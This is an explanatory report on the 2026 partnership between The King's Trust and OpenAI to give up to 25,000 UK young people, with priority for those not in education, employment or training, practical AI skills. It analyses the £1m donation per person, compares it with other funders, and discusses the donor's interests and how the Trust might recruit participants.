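# The King's Trust and OpenAI partnership on AI skills for young people in the UK

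## What The King's Trust and OpenAI announced

On 16 November 2026 The King's Trust, a UK charity for young people, and OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a partnership to help young people learn to use artificial intelligence (AI) at work. OpenAI is giving the charity £1m. The two organisations aim to support up to 25,000 young people across the UK over 18 months, until about May 2028. They will give priority to those who are not in education, employment or training (NEET).

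OpenAI published the terms on its website and described the partnership as part of a wider programme of nationally recognised AI qualifications, which the Trust plans to launch in the coming months. The company is contributing AI expertise as well as money, as Lake reported in *OpenAI commits £1 million to The King's Trust to build AI skills* (2026), an article for the trade news site UK Fundraising. Participants are to get practical AI skills, recognised learning and some work-related experience.

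"Up to 25,000" is a maximum, so the partners could support 10,000 people and still be within the terms. "Support" might mean anything from a single online lesson to a full course with a final assessment. The partners have said NEET young people will be a priority but have announced no minimum share of places for them.

A day after the announcement, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Backs UK Youth AI Training With £1 Million Donation* (2026) described an 18-month programme in which participants would receive nationally recognised qualifications. OpenAI was more cautious in its own summary, saying that the Trust will launch qualifications and that the partnership is part of that effort. It is unclear whether every participant will work towards a qualification or only some.

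### The two organisations

Charles, then Prince of Wales, founded the charity in 1976 as The Prince's Trust, during a period of mass unemployment in the UK. He started it with £7,600 of severance pay from the Navy, according to *50 Years of The King's Trust* (2026), a history on the royal family's website. The money funded pilot projects, including training young offenders as lifeguards, converting an old cricket pavilion for musicians, and giving grants to unemployed young people. In 1990 the charity launched its Team programme, which used young people's interest in music, fashion, media and sport to draw them into its courses. By 2001 it was supporting 25,000 young people a year.

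The charity took its current name after its founder became king. According to FE News' *The King's Trust announces Adobe Partnership*, the charity's first partnership under that name was with the software company Adobe, whose grant was intended to help up to 1,000 young people gain digital and creative skills. The Trust, now in its 50th year, says it has helped more than 1.3 million young people in the UK.

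The partnership's ceiling of 25,000 people in 18 months is about 16,700 a year. That is roughly two-thirds of the number the whole charity supported in 2001, and of its annual average over 50 years. If the partnership comes near that ceiling, it will be a large undertaking by the Trust's standards, unless the contact with each person is brief.

Most of the Trust's work concerns employability, the skills and confidence needed to find and keep a job. On Warwickshire County Council's website, the Trust says its courses and other support help people aged 11 to 30 develop life skills, get ready for work and find job opportunities. It also says that three in four of the young people it supported over the last five years moved into work, education or training. That figure includes those who went on to another course rather than a job, and some of the young people counted would have found work or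 a course without the charity.

The Trust has offered some AI training before. In Northern Ireland, it partnered with the business network Business in the Community and the consulting firm EY to offer NEET young people a programme on careers using AI. The programme uses EY's AI Skills Passport, a Microsoft-accredited course, according to Business in the Community Northern Ireland's *New partnership to help young people unlock skills for the future*.

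Earlier in 2026, the Trust launched a separate, much larger youth initiative with Gareth Southgate, the former England football manager, to build a national network of mentors, coaches and courses. The government is putting £10m into the initiative, which will fully launch in 2027, according to the official announcement, *Major new package of support for young people announced with Kings Trust*. That money is for young people in England, whereas the OpenAI partnership is UK-wide.

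OpenAI develops AI models and sells access to them. According to OpenAI, more than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT by December 2025. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2026) repeated this mission in a public policy agenda in June.

### NEET young people and practical AI skills

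A person is NEET if they have no job and are not in education or training. The headline UK statistics count people aged 16 to 24. Statisticians call people unemployed if they have no job, are looking for one and could start work. People without a job who are not looking for one, or could not start, are "economically inactive". Young people in either group are NEET unless they are studying or training, so a full-time student looking for a weekend job can be unemployed without being NEET.

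The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the UK's official figures, released its latest estimate on 26 November, ten days after the announcement. It put the number of NEET young people at 959,000 in July to September 2026, or 12.7% of everyone aged 16 to 24. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Group, July to September 2026 | Number | Change on the quarter |
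|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 363,000 | down 30,000 |
| Economically inactive | 596,000 | up 8,000 |
| All NEET, aged 16 to 24 | 959,000 | down 22,000 |

The quarterly fall came entirely from the unemployed group, and the total number of NEET young people was still 17,000 higher than a year earlier. About 62% of them were economically inactive, and the number who were inactive was close to a record, according to EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026). This matters for a work-skills programme because most of the people it would prioritise are not looking for work or could not start a job.

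The new count is consistent with the previous one. ONS's August bulletin, *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026), estimated that 981,000 young people, or 13.0%, were NEET in April to June, and a fall of 22,000 gives 959,000. ONS warns in the same bulletin that the household survey is still somewhat volatile, especially for small groups such as this one, so a change of 22,000 in one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The level is more reliable, and it is high by international standards. Vigar (2026), in *Responding to the latest NEET data, November 2026*, quotes Emily Andrews of the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, who contrasted the 12.7% rate with rates below 10% in the best-performing countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

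The partnership is small relative to this population. If all 25,000 participants were NEET and aged 16 to 24, they would make up 2.6% of the current total of 959,000. The share of people reached would be lower, because young people move in and out of the group and many more than 959,000 will spend part of the 18 months in it.

Here, "practical AI skills" means being able to use AI tools for ordinary work tasks, check their output and know when not to use them. A shop worker with these skills might ask a chatbot to draft a reply to a complaint without giving it the customer's personal details, then check the draft against the shop's refund policy. The term doesn't cover building AI systems, which requires programming and mathematics.

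Some evidence suggests that NEET young people lack such skills. The Trust took part in a research project with Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and others, which began in September 2024 under the youth employment charity Movement to Work. Movement to Work's *Levelling the Playing Field* found that most NEET young people had heard of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request, but very few used it to look for a job. The researchers attributed this to a lack of AI literacy and confidence, not a lack of interest.

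### Statements at the launch

Jonathan Townsend, the Trust's UK chief executive, presented the partnership as a way to give young people some control over an inevitable change, saying, "We want young people to shape the future, not be shaped by it." Tom Duff Gordon, who heads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that young people outside work and education deserve "a real foothold in the AI economy". Neither remark included a figure or a promise of jobs.

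The third statement came from Alan Milburn, a former health secretary. Healthcare Management's *Number of young people not in education, employment or training rises* notes that Milburn began an investigation into NEET young people in November 2025. The government had commissioned it as an independent review. He welcomed the partnership and said that AI would bring both disruption and opportunity. He argued that young people should get a fair share of the opportunity and not be left to bear the disruption.

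Milburn's review appeared the next day, 17 November, with the aim of cutting the NEET rate to about 5% by 2036. His role gives his endorsement some weight, but he endorsed the partnership's purpose. At the time, the partners had not published a syllabus or named a qualification that outsiders could assess.

The announcement also drew on a survey by The Open University, a British distance-learning university, of 1,000 NEET people aged 16 to 24. Of these, 68% said they would be willing to train or improve their skills if it helped their job prospects. This is somewhat encouraging for recruitment, but the question was about training in general, and people who say they would take a course may not turn up for one.

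### What the partners have yet to publish

On 2 December, more than two weeks after the launch, Lake reported that neither organisation had named the qualifications or said how they would allocate the donation. Other basic details were missing at the time.

| Subject | Settled | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £1m from OpenAI, plus its expertise | How the Trust will divide the £1m; what form the expertise will take |
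| People | Up to 25,000 across the UK; priority for those who are NEET | Age limits and other entry rules |
| Teaching | Practical AI skills, with work-related experience | Hours of teaching; which AI tools learners will use |
| Qualifications | Part of a nationally recognised programme | Their names; how many participants will take one |
| Results | An aim to support up to 25,000 | Who counts as "supported"; how and when the partners will report |

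One reason for the gaps is that the Trust is still working out what to teach. It is consulting employers, AI specialists and young people about the skills people need in workplaces that use AI every day, and how those skills can complement the employability support it already gives. Consulting before setting the syllabus is sensible, but it means the partners announced the number of people before they had settled what those people would receive.

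Some of the missing details, most clearly the number of teaching hours, would determine what kind of programme this is. The £1m donation comes to £40 for each of the 25,000 people if nobody else contributes. That could pay for an afternoon on an online module, but a course of several weeks with a tutor would need far more. The Trust may well add money from other sources.

Entry rules matter because the Trust usually helps a much wider age range than the NEET statistics cover. A 27-year-old who is out of work can ordinarily get help from the Trust but is not counted among the 959,000, and a 15-year-old at school is also within the Trust's range. The partners could truthfully say they had given NEET applicants priority even if they filled many places with young people already in school, college or work, who are easier to find and teach.

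The choice of tools is delicate because OpenAI, the donor, has an obvious interest in young workers who are used to ChatGPT. It already has free learning resources in its OpenAI Academy, and in December 2025 it launched AI Foundations courses as part of a certification scheme. The Trust could build on that material, use the EY course it already offers in Northern Ireland, or write a new course covering products from several companies. Each option would give learners rather different experience and would benefit OpenAI differently.

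"Nationally recognised" could refer to regulated qualifications, which have an official regulator and a stated level and size, or to unregulated certificates that employers tend to accept. Once the Trust publishes the qualifications' names, anyone can check which it means.

Time is the other constraint. Reaching 25,000 people over the full 18 months would mean taking on about 1,400 a month. The partners have given no date for the qualifications beyond "the coming months", and the longer preparation takes, the more people the Trust will have to take on each month afterwards to reach that ceiling. If the first learners start in mid-May 2027, the Trust will have a year left and need to take on nearly 2,100 people a month.

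## What £1m pays for and what the donor gains

OpenAI's £1m donation provides at least £40 per person, based on a maximum of 25,000 participants. With 10,000 participants, it would provide £100 each. Any other money for the wider qualifications programme would raise the amount per person further.

### Comparison with other programmes

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is funding the most similar programme through Good Things Foundation, a charity that helps people who lack digital skills. Google.org is giving £1.1m to train at least 11,250 low-skilled workers, according to Good Things Foundation's *Good Things secures £1.1 Million from Google.org to equip UK Workers* (2026). Learners will take Google's AI Professional Certificate in local community settings, with extra help to finish it. The grant also pays to prepare about 30 community organisations to teach, and the project runs until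 January 2028.

National Grid, the electricity network company, plans to spend far more on each person. Its £5m fund will support about 5,000 NEET young people over five years, starting in the first half of 2027, according to *National Grid backs PM's education reforms with new £5 million jobs programme* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The fund will pay for practical training, qualifications and mentoring, including routes into energy jobs.

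School programmes can cost very little per person. Google.org gave $10m to Experience AI, a set of AI lessons from the AI company Google DeepMind and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity. The aim was to reach more than 2 million students in three years, according to the foundation's *Experience AI expands to reach over 2 million students*.

| Donor and recipient | Sum | People | Per person | What it buys |
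|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google.org to the Raspberry Pi Foundation | $10m | More than 2 million | Under $5 | AI lessons in schools |
| OpenAI to the Trust | £1m | Up to 25,000 | At least £40 | Practical AI skills; teaching hours unpublished |
| Google.org to Good Things Foundation | £1.1m | At least 11,250 | At most £98 | A certificate course with local support |
| National Grid's fund | £5m | About 5,000 | About £1,000 | Training, qualifications and mentoring |

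These are budgets and targets, so they show what each funder expected a place to cost. OpenAI's £1m would cover about 10,200 people at Good Things Foundation's rate and 1,000 at National Grid's.

The gap between £40 and £98 is probably wider than it looks. Good Things Foundation has promised that a minimum number of people will complete a named certificate, while the Trust and OpenAI have set a maximum number they will "support". Good Things Foundation's learners are in work or between jobs, so many should need less help than a young person who has never had a job. National Grid's fund is for the same group that the partnership prioritises and has 25 times as much money per person.

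### What the Trust usually spends

The Trust's own courses mostly cost more than £40 as well. In the year to March 2025, it had an income of £65.2m, spent £63.0m and supported 67,368 young people in the UK, according to its *Group Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). Its spending came to about £935 per person, or £715 excluding fundraising. It supported a similar number the following year, 68,370, according to its *2025/26 Group Impact Report* (2026).

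The average covers courses with very different costs per person. The costs below are the Trust's 2024/25 spending on each of four programmes, divided by the number of people on it.

| Programme | Length | People | Spending | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve, for school pupils | Often two school years | 44,437 | £2.9m | £64 |
| Team, a personal development course | 12 weeks, at least 420 hours | 5,818 | £1.8m | £308 |
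| Get Started, a short confidence-building course | Five days | 1,430 | £4.9m | £3,445 |
| Explore, for people who need more stability in their lives | About 80 hours over three months | 929 | £10.5m | £11,258 |

The Trust's cost per person depends more on who supplies the staff than on how long a programme lasts. Team lasts much longer than Get Started but costs the Trust a tenth as much per person. Schools run Achieve with the Trust's help, and further education colleges and fire services help to run Team, so these organisations pay much of the real cost. On Explore, by contrast, the Trust spent £4m on its own frontline staff for 929 people.

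The two highest figures overstate what one more participant would cost, because more than half of each is a share of central costs such as offices, IT and marketing. Get Started's participant numbers also fell by nearly half in a year while its spending fell by only a fifth, which raised the cost per person from about £2,240. But a five-day course at a third of the 2024/25 cost would still come to many times £40.

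Excluding central costs, the Trust spent about £39 on each Achieve participant, almost the same as the £40 per person that OpenAI's donation provides. That amount can be enough where a school already has a teacher, a classroom and a group of pupils. Young people who are NEET have none of these, so the Trust would need colleges, jobcentres or local charities to supply tutors and rooms.

The King's Trust could instead add AI lessons to courses it already runs. The Trust said in its impact report that it was introducing AI and digital skills into its programmes, along with guidance on how AI is changing different jobs. An extra £40 would go much further on an existing course, because the Trust has already paid to recruit and support the participants.

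However, only 13,130 people joined the Trust's employability programmes, for those aged 16 to 30, in 2024/25. At that rate, about 19,700 would join over 18 months, so the Trust would need another 5,300 people to reach 25,000 even if everyone who joined took an AI module. It would also be adding AI training for people it was going to help anyway, which may be worthwhile but is a smaller achievement than finding 25,000 new people.

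### How much teaching £40 buys

Suppose a tutor costs £35 an hour and teaches groups of 12. Each hour then costs £2.92 per learner, so £40 per learner pays for 13.7 hours of teaching, or about two working days. That would leave nothing for recruitment, laptops, rooms or assessment. If those took half the money, the rest would pay for 6.9 hours of teaching.

Attendance changes the result a good deal, because a tutor costs the same whether 12 people come or eight. With eight, £40 buys only 9.1 hours each, or 4.6 if half the money goes on other costs. A real tutor may cost more or less than £35 an hour, which would change these figures.

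With £1,000 per person, the Trust could provide sixty hours of group teaching, which would cost £175 at the same rates, and ten hours of individual mentoring, which would cost £350. That would leave £475 for recruitment, travel, equipment and assessment. But the donation would then cover only 1,000 people, which is 4% of the announced maximum and about one in every 960 young people currently NEET.

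The Trust therefore has to offer a short course to many people, long support to a few, or a mix of the two. A short course suits someone who is nearly ready for work and mainly needs to learn what a chatbot is good for, where it goes wrong and what information to keep out of it. That person may get little from another month of lessons. Short courses are also easier to rewrite when the tools change, which happens every few months.

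The case for longer support is that most NEET young people are economically inactive, and AI lessons alone will do little for someone who is ill, caring for a relative or afraid of a job interview. The Trust already seems to accept this for the people with the most difficult lives, judging by its spending on Explore. But longer support is poor value if the places go to confident applicants who would have found work without it.

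The Trust could meet the announced terms with a mix of short and long places. For example, it could spend £20 on each of 24,500 people, enough for an online introduction and perhaps one group session, and £1,000 on each of another 500, for a total of £990,000. This is probably the most sensible use of the money if staff reserve the longer places for people who need them. However, 98% of the people in the headline figure would have received £20 worth of help, so the Trust should report the two groups separately.

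These sums don't show which option is the best value, because a £1,000 course that gets many people into work could cost less per additional job than a £40 course that gets almost nobody into work.

### The Trust's other technology funders

Other donors may ease the budget. Lake, citing an article in AI Magazine, reported that the Trust's AI skills work also has a £1.2m grant from Google.org. If the Trust spent both donations on the same 25,000 people, it would have £88 per person, close to Good Things Foundation's figure.

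That total is speculative. Google launched a UK training campaign in March with nearly £2m of Google.org grants, and *Google's 'AI Works for Britain' aims to help stuck Brits unlock progression* (Alessi, 2026) lists Good Things Foundation, INCO and Chance as the recipients. INCO and Chance are working with universities on AI training and career coaching. The Trust is not listed, so its grant is presumably separate and may be for different people or a different period.

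Adobe's contribution is better documented than OpenAI's. It gave the Trust £154,000 for up to 1,000 people, according to Better Society's *Adobe hands royal charity £154k to boost young people's digital skills*. That is at least £154 each, nearly four times OpenAI's minimum per person. The grant was meant to expand existing courses in places that lacked money for digital skills, and Adobe was also piloting a two-week course in areas of high unemployment, as FE News reported. Adobe's money therefore added to other funding for the courses, and OpenAI's may do the same.

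Apple has worked with the Trust since 2019, mostly by supplying technology and teaching materials. Young people on Achieve use its coding resources to design apps, and those on Team can use its devices. In October 2026 the two organisations launched Creative Labs, workshops with Apple's experts for people aged 18 to 30 who want creative careers, according to WebWire's *Apple and The King's Trust launch initiative to empower the next generation*. The first group has up to 20 places. Apple and the Trust are also writing AI literacy materials for teachers and young people. Apple's announcement included no funding figure.

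The Trust can add some money of its own. It earned £870,000 from qualifications in 2024/25, and in March 2025 its trustees set aside £6m for new centres and technology. It also has experience combining money from different funders. The government's £10m for the youth initiative with Gareth Southgate is meant to attract the same amount from companies and philanthropists, which would create a £20m programme over four years.

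### OpenAI's interests in the UK

OpenAI has commercial and political reasons to want a good reputation in Britain. In July 2025, it said the UK was among its three largest markets for paid subscribers and for developers who build products on its models (OpenAI, 2025). That month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum of understanding with Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

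The memorandum contains non-binding commitments to explore cooperation on using advanced AI throughout government and the private sector, and on building AI infrastructure such as data centres. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also agreed to look at sharing more technical information.

The government was already using OpenAI's technology by then. Officials had built a chatbot on it to help small businesses find advice on the GOV.UK website. It also supported parts of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, including one that sorts the public's responses to consultations. The government is therefore both a customer and a potential regulator of OpenAI, so ministers' opinions of the company matter to its business.

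The donation fits into this relationship. OpenAI published both the memorandum and the Trust's partnership under "Global Affairs", the part of its website for policy news, and the head of its policy work in the region spoke for it at the launch. It has also linked its name to a charity that the King founded, on a subject that ministers care about, a day before a major government-commissioned review of that subject. That is valuable publicity for £1m. Any effect on decisions about contracts or regulation is conjecture.

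OpenAI has made similar agreements elsewhere. In the United States, it is giving $10m over five years to the National Academy for AI Instruction, which it launched with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, so OpenAI's contribution comes to $25 per teacher. OpenAI was the first partner to pledge support, and money from others would raise the total per teacher.

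Another American agreement has a clearer link to a product. In August 2026 OpenAI announced an AI education partnership with CodeAI, which offers a free high-school course on AI. The announcement coincided with the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a new version of ChatGPT for the same age group. The two organisations are setting up an advisory council whose guidance will help shape that product, according to OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026).

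The Trust's participants are less attractive as direct customers. There are at most 25,000 of them, and many have little money. By comparison, more than 800 million people were already using ChatGPT each week a year ago. If one in ten participants later became a paying subscriber because of the course, OpenAI would have spent £400 to win each one. It could probably find subscribers more cheaply through advertising. The company has more to gain from goodwill, learning how inexperienced workers use its product, and the habits those workers take into jobs where an employer pays for the software.

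### The argument over company-funded training

The main objection to gifts like this is that they let a company advertise while appearing charitable. People tend to keep using the tool they learned on, and a course from its maker is unlikely to spend much time on rival products or on tasks for which AI is a bad choice. Working with a charity also gives the company credibility with young people and their families that ordinary advertising could not.

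Google's AI training can lead learners to its products. People who enrol on its AI Professional Certificate can get three free months of Google AI Pro, its paid AI service, according to Google's *Training & Tools to Grow Your Business or Career*. Good Things Foundation's learners will take the same certificate, although it is unclear whether they will get the free months. In the campaign that Alessi described, Google combined charitable grants with a university tour named after Gemini, its chatbot, and pop-up stalls showing the public how to use AI, which makes the charity hard to separate from the marketing.

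A related worry is that companies gain political influence. The government wants 7.5 million workers to gain essential AI skills by 2030 and is relying on companies including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA to help, according to the UK Government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*. Ministers who need companies' help to meet a target have a reason to avoid offending them. Companies that write the courses can also influence what counts as an AI skill. They might teach people to write good prompts but leave out how to challenge an employer's use of AI in hiring.

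The usual reply is that charities would otherwise go without the money and expertise. When Adobe made its grant, Julia Beaumont, the Trust's chief technology officer, argued that the charity could help more young people by combining its own experience with Adobe's tools and training. Vicki Sellick, the chief executive of Good Things Foundation, made a similar argument about working with Google.org. Kyle defended the 2025 memorandum more broadly, saying that AI could help to fix the health service and remove barriers to opportunity, and that this "can't be achieved without companies like OpenAI". None of the three is disinterested, because each was speaking about their own organisation's partner.

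Excluding gifts to its endowment, the Trust's income fell from £78.7m in the year to March 2022 to £63.9m in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE KING'S TRUST*. Public-sector contracts brought in £7.8m in 2024/25, down from £9.0m a year earlier, partly because European Union funding had ended. The Trust made redundancy and other exit payments to 119 employees and supported nearly 6,000 fewer young people than the year before. Without OpenAI's money, a charity in that position might run a much smaller course or none, rather than find neutral funding for the same one.

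The argument about expertise is weaker. OpenAI's staff know how their models fail and what is coming next, which is useful to anyone writing a syllabus. But teaching a nervous 19-year-old to check a chatbot's answer requires a good tutor more than an AI researcher. Free general materials also already exist, such as Good Things Foundation's open website of short lessons that cover when to use generative AI and when not to.

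On balance, taking the donation seems reasonable. The sum is modest, young people need the training, and those who learn to check one chatbot's work can apply most of that to another. The objections are good reasons for the Trust to attach conditions, but they would justify refusing only if OpenAI insisted on controlling the course.

### Terms that would protect the Trust's independence

The Trust is in a strong position to ask for conditions because it could lose the donation without serious damage. Spread over 18 months, £1m is about £667,000 a year, or 1% of the Trust's 2024/25 income and 5% of what companies gave it that year. The Trust also has other technology partners, including EY, whose AI course it already offers in Northern Ireland. It says it has guidance on accepting and refusing donations and assesses risks, and its trustees' finance and risk committee receives reports on ethical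 fundraising. The agreement with OpenAI needs more specific rules than these.

Control of the syllabus matters most. OpenAI's experts could comment on drafts, but the Trust should make the final decision and be free to teach with other companies' tools. The payments should not depend on how many participants open ChatGPT accounts or how often they use them, because such a target would push the Trust's tutors to promote ChatGPT, whatever the syllabus contained.

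The agreement should also protect participants. Many will be young adults with no income, and some may mention health problems or difficult family lives to a chatbot during an exercise. The agreement should stop OpenAI from using their contact details for marketing and from training models on what they type in lessons. Participants should be able to finish the course without opening an OpenAI account.

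The Trust should also be free to publish the results of an evaluation of its courses, good or bad, without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI has accepted this principle elsewhere. In November 2026 it committed $2m to a research network on AI and children, whose research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The money will help to develop tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*.

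Publishing the agreement, or at least its main conditions, would let outsiders check all this. The Trust's accounts will eventually help too, because a charity must record money given for a particular purpose as restricted and spend it only on that purpose. Of the Trust's £14.3m in corporate donations in 2024/25, £10.6m was restricted. The Trust also values donated services at the price it would otherwise have paid, so the accounts could include a figure for OpenAI's expertise. The Trust signed its 2024/25 accounts in September 2025, nearly six months after the year ended. If it keeps to that timetable, the accounts covering the partnership's first four and a half months will be ready in about September 2027, more than halfway through its 18 months. The Trust would therefore do better to publish a budget before the first courses start.

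## Enrolling young people who are out of work and education

The Trust has to find the young people the partners have promised to prioritise before it can spend OpenAI's money well. There are 959,000 young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), many times more than the 25,000 places. But they are out of work for very different reasons, and those who most need help are often the hardest to find.

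### Who is NEET

Men and women are NEET in almost equal numbers, but women are much more likely to be economically inactive, according to ONS's November bulletin.

| July to September 2026 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 222,000 | 141,000 |
| Economically inactive | 261,000 | 335,000 |
| All NEET, aged 16 to 24 | 483,000 | 476,000 |
| Change on the year | down 24,000 | up 41,000 |

Seven in ten NEET women are inactive, compared with 54% of NEET men. Men make up 61% of the unemployed group, so a programme that recruited only jobseekers would tend to recruit more men than women, while the number of NEET women is rising.

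Most of the group are adults, with about 867,000 aged 18 to 24 and 92,000 aged 16 or 17. In England the NEET rate reaches 20% among 21-year-olds, according to *Young people and work*, the interim report of Milburn's review, published in May 2026. Many potential participants left school several years ago.

In 2025, 44% of NEET young people had a health condition that limited the work they could do, up from 26% in 2015. Among those with a disability, 43% gave mental health as their main condition, up from 24% in 2011.

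Their qualifications vary widely. Four in ten have at least A-levels or an equivalent, and some have degrees. Others left school without good GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. It would be hard for a single AI course to suit both a graduate and someone who finds reading difficult.

The share of young people who are NEET also varies by place and family background. Almost a quarter of young people in Blackpool are NEET, compared with fewer than one in ten in Bath. The rate is 22% for those from lower working-class families and 9% for those from higher professional ones. More than 40% of young people who have been in care are NEET by age 20.

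For a work-skills programme, the most important facts about NEET young people may be whether they have ever had a job and how long they have been NEET. Over 60% have never had a job, up from 42% twenty years ago. Of those who have been NEET for less than a year, 65% are back in work or education the following year, compared with only 25% of those who have been NEET for longer.

The partnership would reach 2.6% of the UK's NEET young people if all 25,000 participants were NEET, and 1.3% if half were. How many participants are NEET will depend on what "priority" means. It might mean reserving places for NEET applicants or just putting them first on a waiting list.

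### Milburn's explanation and the government's response

Milburn blamed institutions much more than young people. He argued that entry-level jobs have become scarcer and more demanding, and that employers increasingly screen applicants with online tests and recorded interviews. The number of young people starting apprenticeships has fallen by over 40%. Schools and colleges are held accountable for exam results and student numbers, but much less for whether their students find work.

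Milburn was equally critical of health and welfare services. The health service often treats young people without helping them back into a job or course. The benefits system can leave someone with a health condition better off, and under less pressure, if they stop looking for work. Councils largely stop tracking young people at 18, and nobody else takes over. He warned that without changes, the NEET rate could pass 16% within five years, or more than 1.25 million people.

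Part of this diagnosis counts against programmes like the partnership. Milburn argued that governments had concentrated on making young people more employable, through skills courses and help with CVs, while the labour market offered them fewer ways in. He also wrote that adding another short-term programme to a fragmented system would not be enough, and an 18-month AI skills programme largely fits that description. His support for the partnership is consistent with this view, because he accepted that many earlier schemes had helped the people they reached. But his argument gives little reason to expect the partnership to change the national total.

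The UK differs from similar countries more in its lack of young people in education than in its lack of young people in jobs, according to *Can Milburn rise to the scale of Britain's NEETs challenge?* by Clegg and Cominetti (2026) of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. If they are right, a participant who goes on to college may be as much of a success as one who finds a job.

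Milburn's final report, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), proposed a ten-year programme to guarantee every young person the opportunity to earn or learn. According to Elton's *Milburn Review* (2026), this guarantee would be a legal right, within a package costing £5.8bn. Business Quarter reported that the plan would create about 500,000 extra job and education opportunities by 2036, including 170,000 through incentives for employers. Apprenticeship starts among under-25s would rise from about 172,000 a year to 270,000.

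The proposal that matters most for the Trust is a Youth Opportunity Service, which mayors and groups of councils in England would run with an extra £1.9bn. According to *The Milburn Review reviewed* (Evans, 2026), it would be open to all young people, whether or not they claim benefits. Evans, the chief executive of the Learning and Work Institute, broadly agreed with how the extra money would be spent but doubted the figures. The review's unpublished modelling predicts that the share of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) would fall to 6.8%, and the review relies on economic growth to lower it further, to about 5%. The plan would also pay for itself only if the government cut benefits for young people with health conditions. Those cuts would be severe, according to *The Milburn report and youth unemployment* (Gopal, 2026).

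The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the plan ambitious but incomplete in *Milburn's ambitious NEETs reform vision leaves difficult questions unanswered*. A month earlier, in *Fixing NEETs support should be part of wider health and disability benefits reform*, it had argued against creating a separate benefits system for young people. Under a separate system, a claimant's income could change sharply on their 25th birthday.

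Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, promised a "whole new system for young people", according to PoliticsHome's *Government Promises 'Whole New System' To Tackle NEETs Crisis* (2026). The government accepted the review's core principles but has not yet decided most of the details. It will start opening locally led youth services in 2027 and publish its full plans in a White Paper that year, with legislation to follow, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026). It has also promised every young person a college place, training, an apprenticeship, high-quality work experience or a job.

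The new services will therefore start partway through the partnership at the earliest. Until then, the Trust will have to recruit through the fragmented system that Milburn criticised.

### Willingness to train

The partners' evidence of demand was The Open University's survey of NEET young people, which the university summarised in *Open University report questions whether support for NEETs is needed...* As well as the 68% who were willing to train, the survey found that 40% considered mental health a barrier to being ready for work, 37% mentioned a lack of experience and 35% felt underqualified. An AI course with a certificate and some work experience could help with the lack of experience and qualifications, but would do little for mental health.

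Telling a researcher that you would take a course is easier than enrolling. The respondents did not have to pick a date, travel to an unfamiliar building or admit to a tutor that they find writing hard. They were also agreeing to training that would improve their prospects, and nobody can yet promise that the Trust's AI course will do that.

People are much less enthusiastic about training when they can choose something else. The polling company YouGov surveyed 417 NEET people for Milburn's review in March and April 2026. While 84% wanted to be in work, education or training, more than half wanted a job and only 7% wanted vocational training, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Survey of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET)* (2026).

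These results are compatible with The Open University's. Many young people will accept training as a way into a job, but few want it for its own sake. The Trust would probably recruit more young people by advertising the work experience and any job interviews than by advertising AI. In The Open University's survey, 42% thought AI threatened their job prospects, which could attract them to an AI course or put them off.

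Even YouGov's respondents were probably closer to work than most NEET young people. They had signed up to a survey panel, and only 38% had never done paid work, compared with over 60% in the national figures Milburn used.

The careers research website Prospects Luminate found somewhat more interest in studying. In its *Information gap exists for NEETs who want to study* (2026), 16% of NEET respondents planned to study and another 16% planned to explore both jobs and courses. However, 41% of these people were interested in a postgraduate degree, so they are a poor guide to demand for a basic AI course.

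### Where the Trust could find participants

Jobcentres are the quickest source of referrals because their staff already meet young people who are looking for work. But only about one in four NEET young people claim unemployment-related benefits, according to Evans. That is about 240,000 people. The Trust would need to enrol about one in ten of them to reach 25,000 through jobcentres alone.

About 44% of NEET young people claim no out-of-work benefits, according to a Resolution Foundation estimate that Milburn cited. In England, about 314,000 people aged 18 to 24 are out of work and education and receive no benefits. Not all of them are in trouble, since nearly 40% are looking for a job or a suitable course, and others are on a gap year or waiting for a course to start. Many could be willing to enrol, but no public body is responsible for finding them.

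The government's Youth Guarantee offers another route. It has more than £1.5bn in funding and includes more Youth Hubs, which offer young people employment support outside the jobcentre, according to NCFE's *Why youth employability is a workforce challenge we can't ignore*. The Trust could ask hub staff to refer people whose main need is practical AI skills and to send those with more pressing problems elsewhere.

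Councils are most useful for finding 16- and 17-year-olds, whom they are supposed to track, but their records vary in quality. The proportion of this age group who are NEET or whose activity the council doesn't know ranges from 1% in Barnet to 21.5% in Dudley. Even perfect records would cover only a tenth of NEET young people in the UK, because the rest are 18 or over.

Youth workers and local charities can reach people who avoid official services. A "hyper-local" employment project with sites from Medway to Merseyside showed promise in reaching out-of-work social housing residents who don't usually use mainstream support, according to a notice on the Learning and Work Institute's *Towards full employment*. However, the project was not specifically for young people.

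However, local recruitment takes staff time. Charities told Milburn that they depended on short-term grants and lacked coordinated referral routes. If the Trust paid charities £20 for each person they recruited, the payment would use half of the £40 that OpenAI's donation provides per place.

The Trust also has its own centres and programmes, whose staff already know many suitable young people. Recruiting through them would be the cheapest way to fill places, but it would bring in few people who are new to the Trust.

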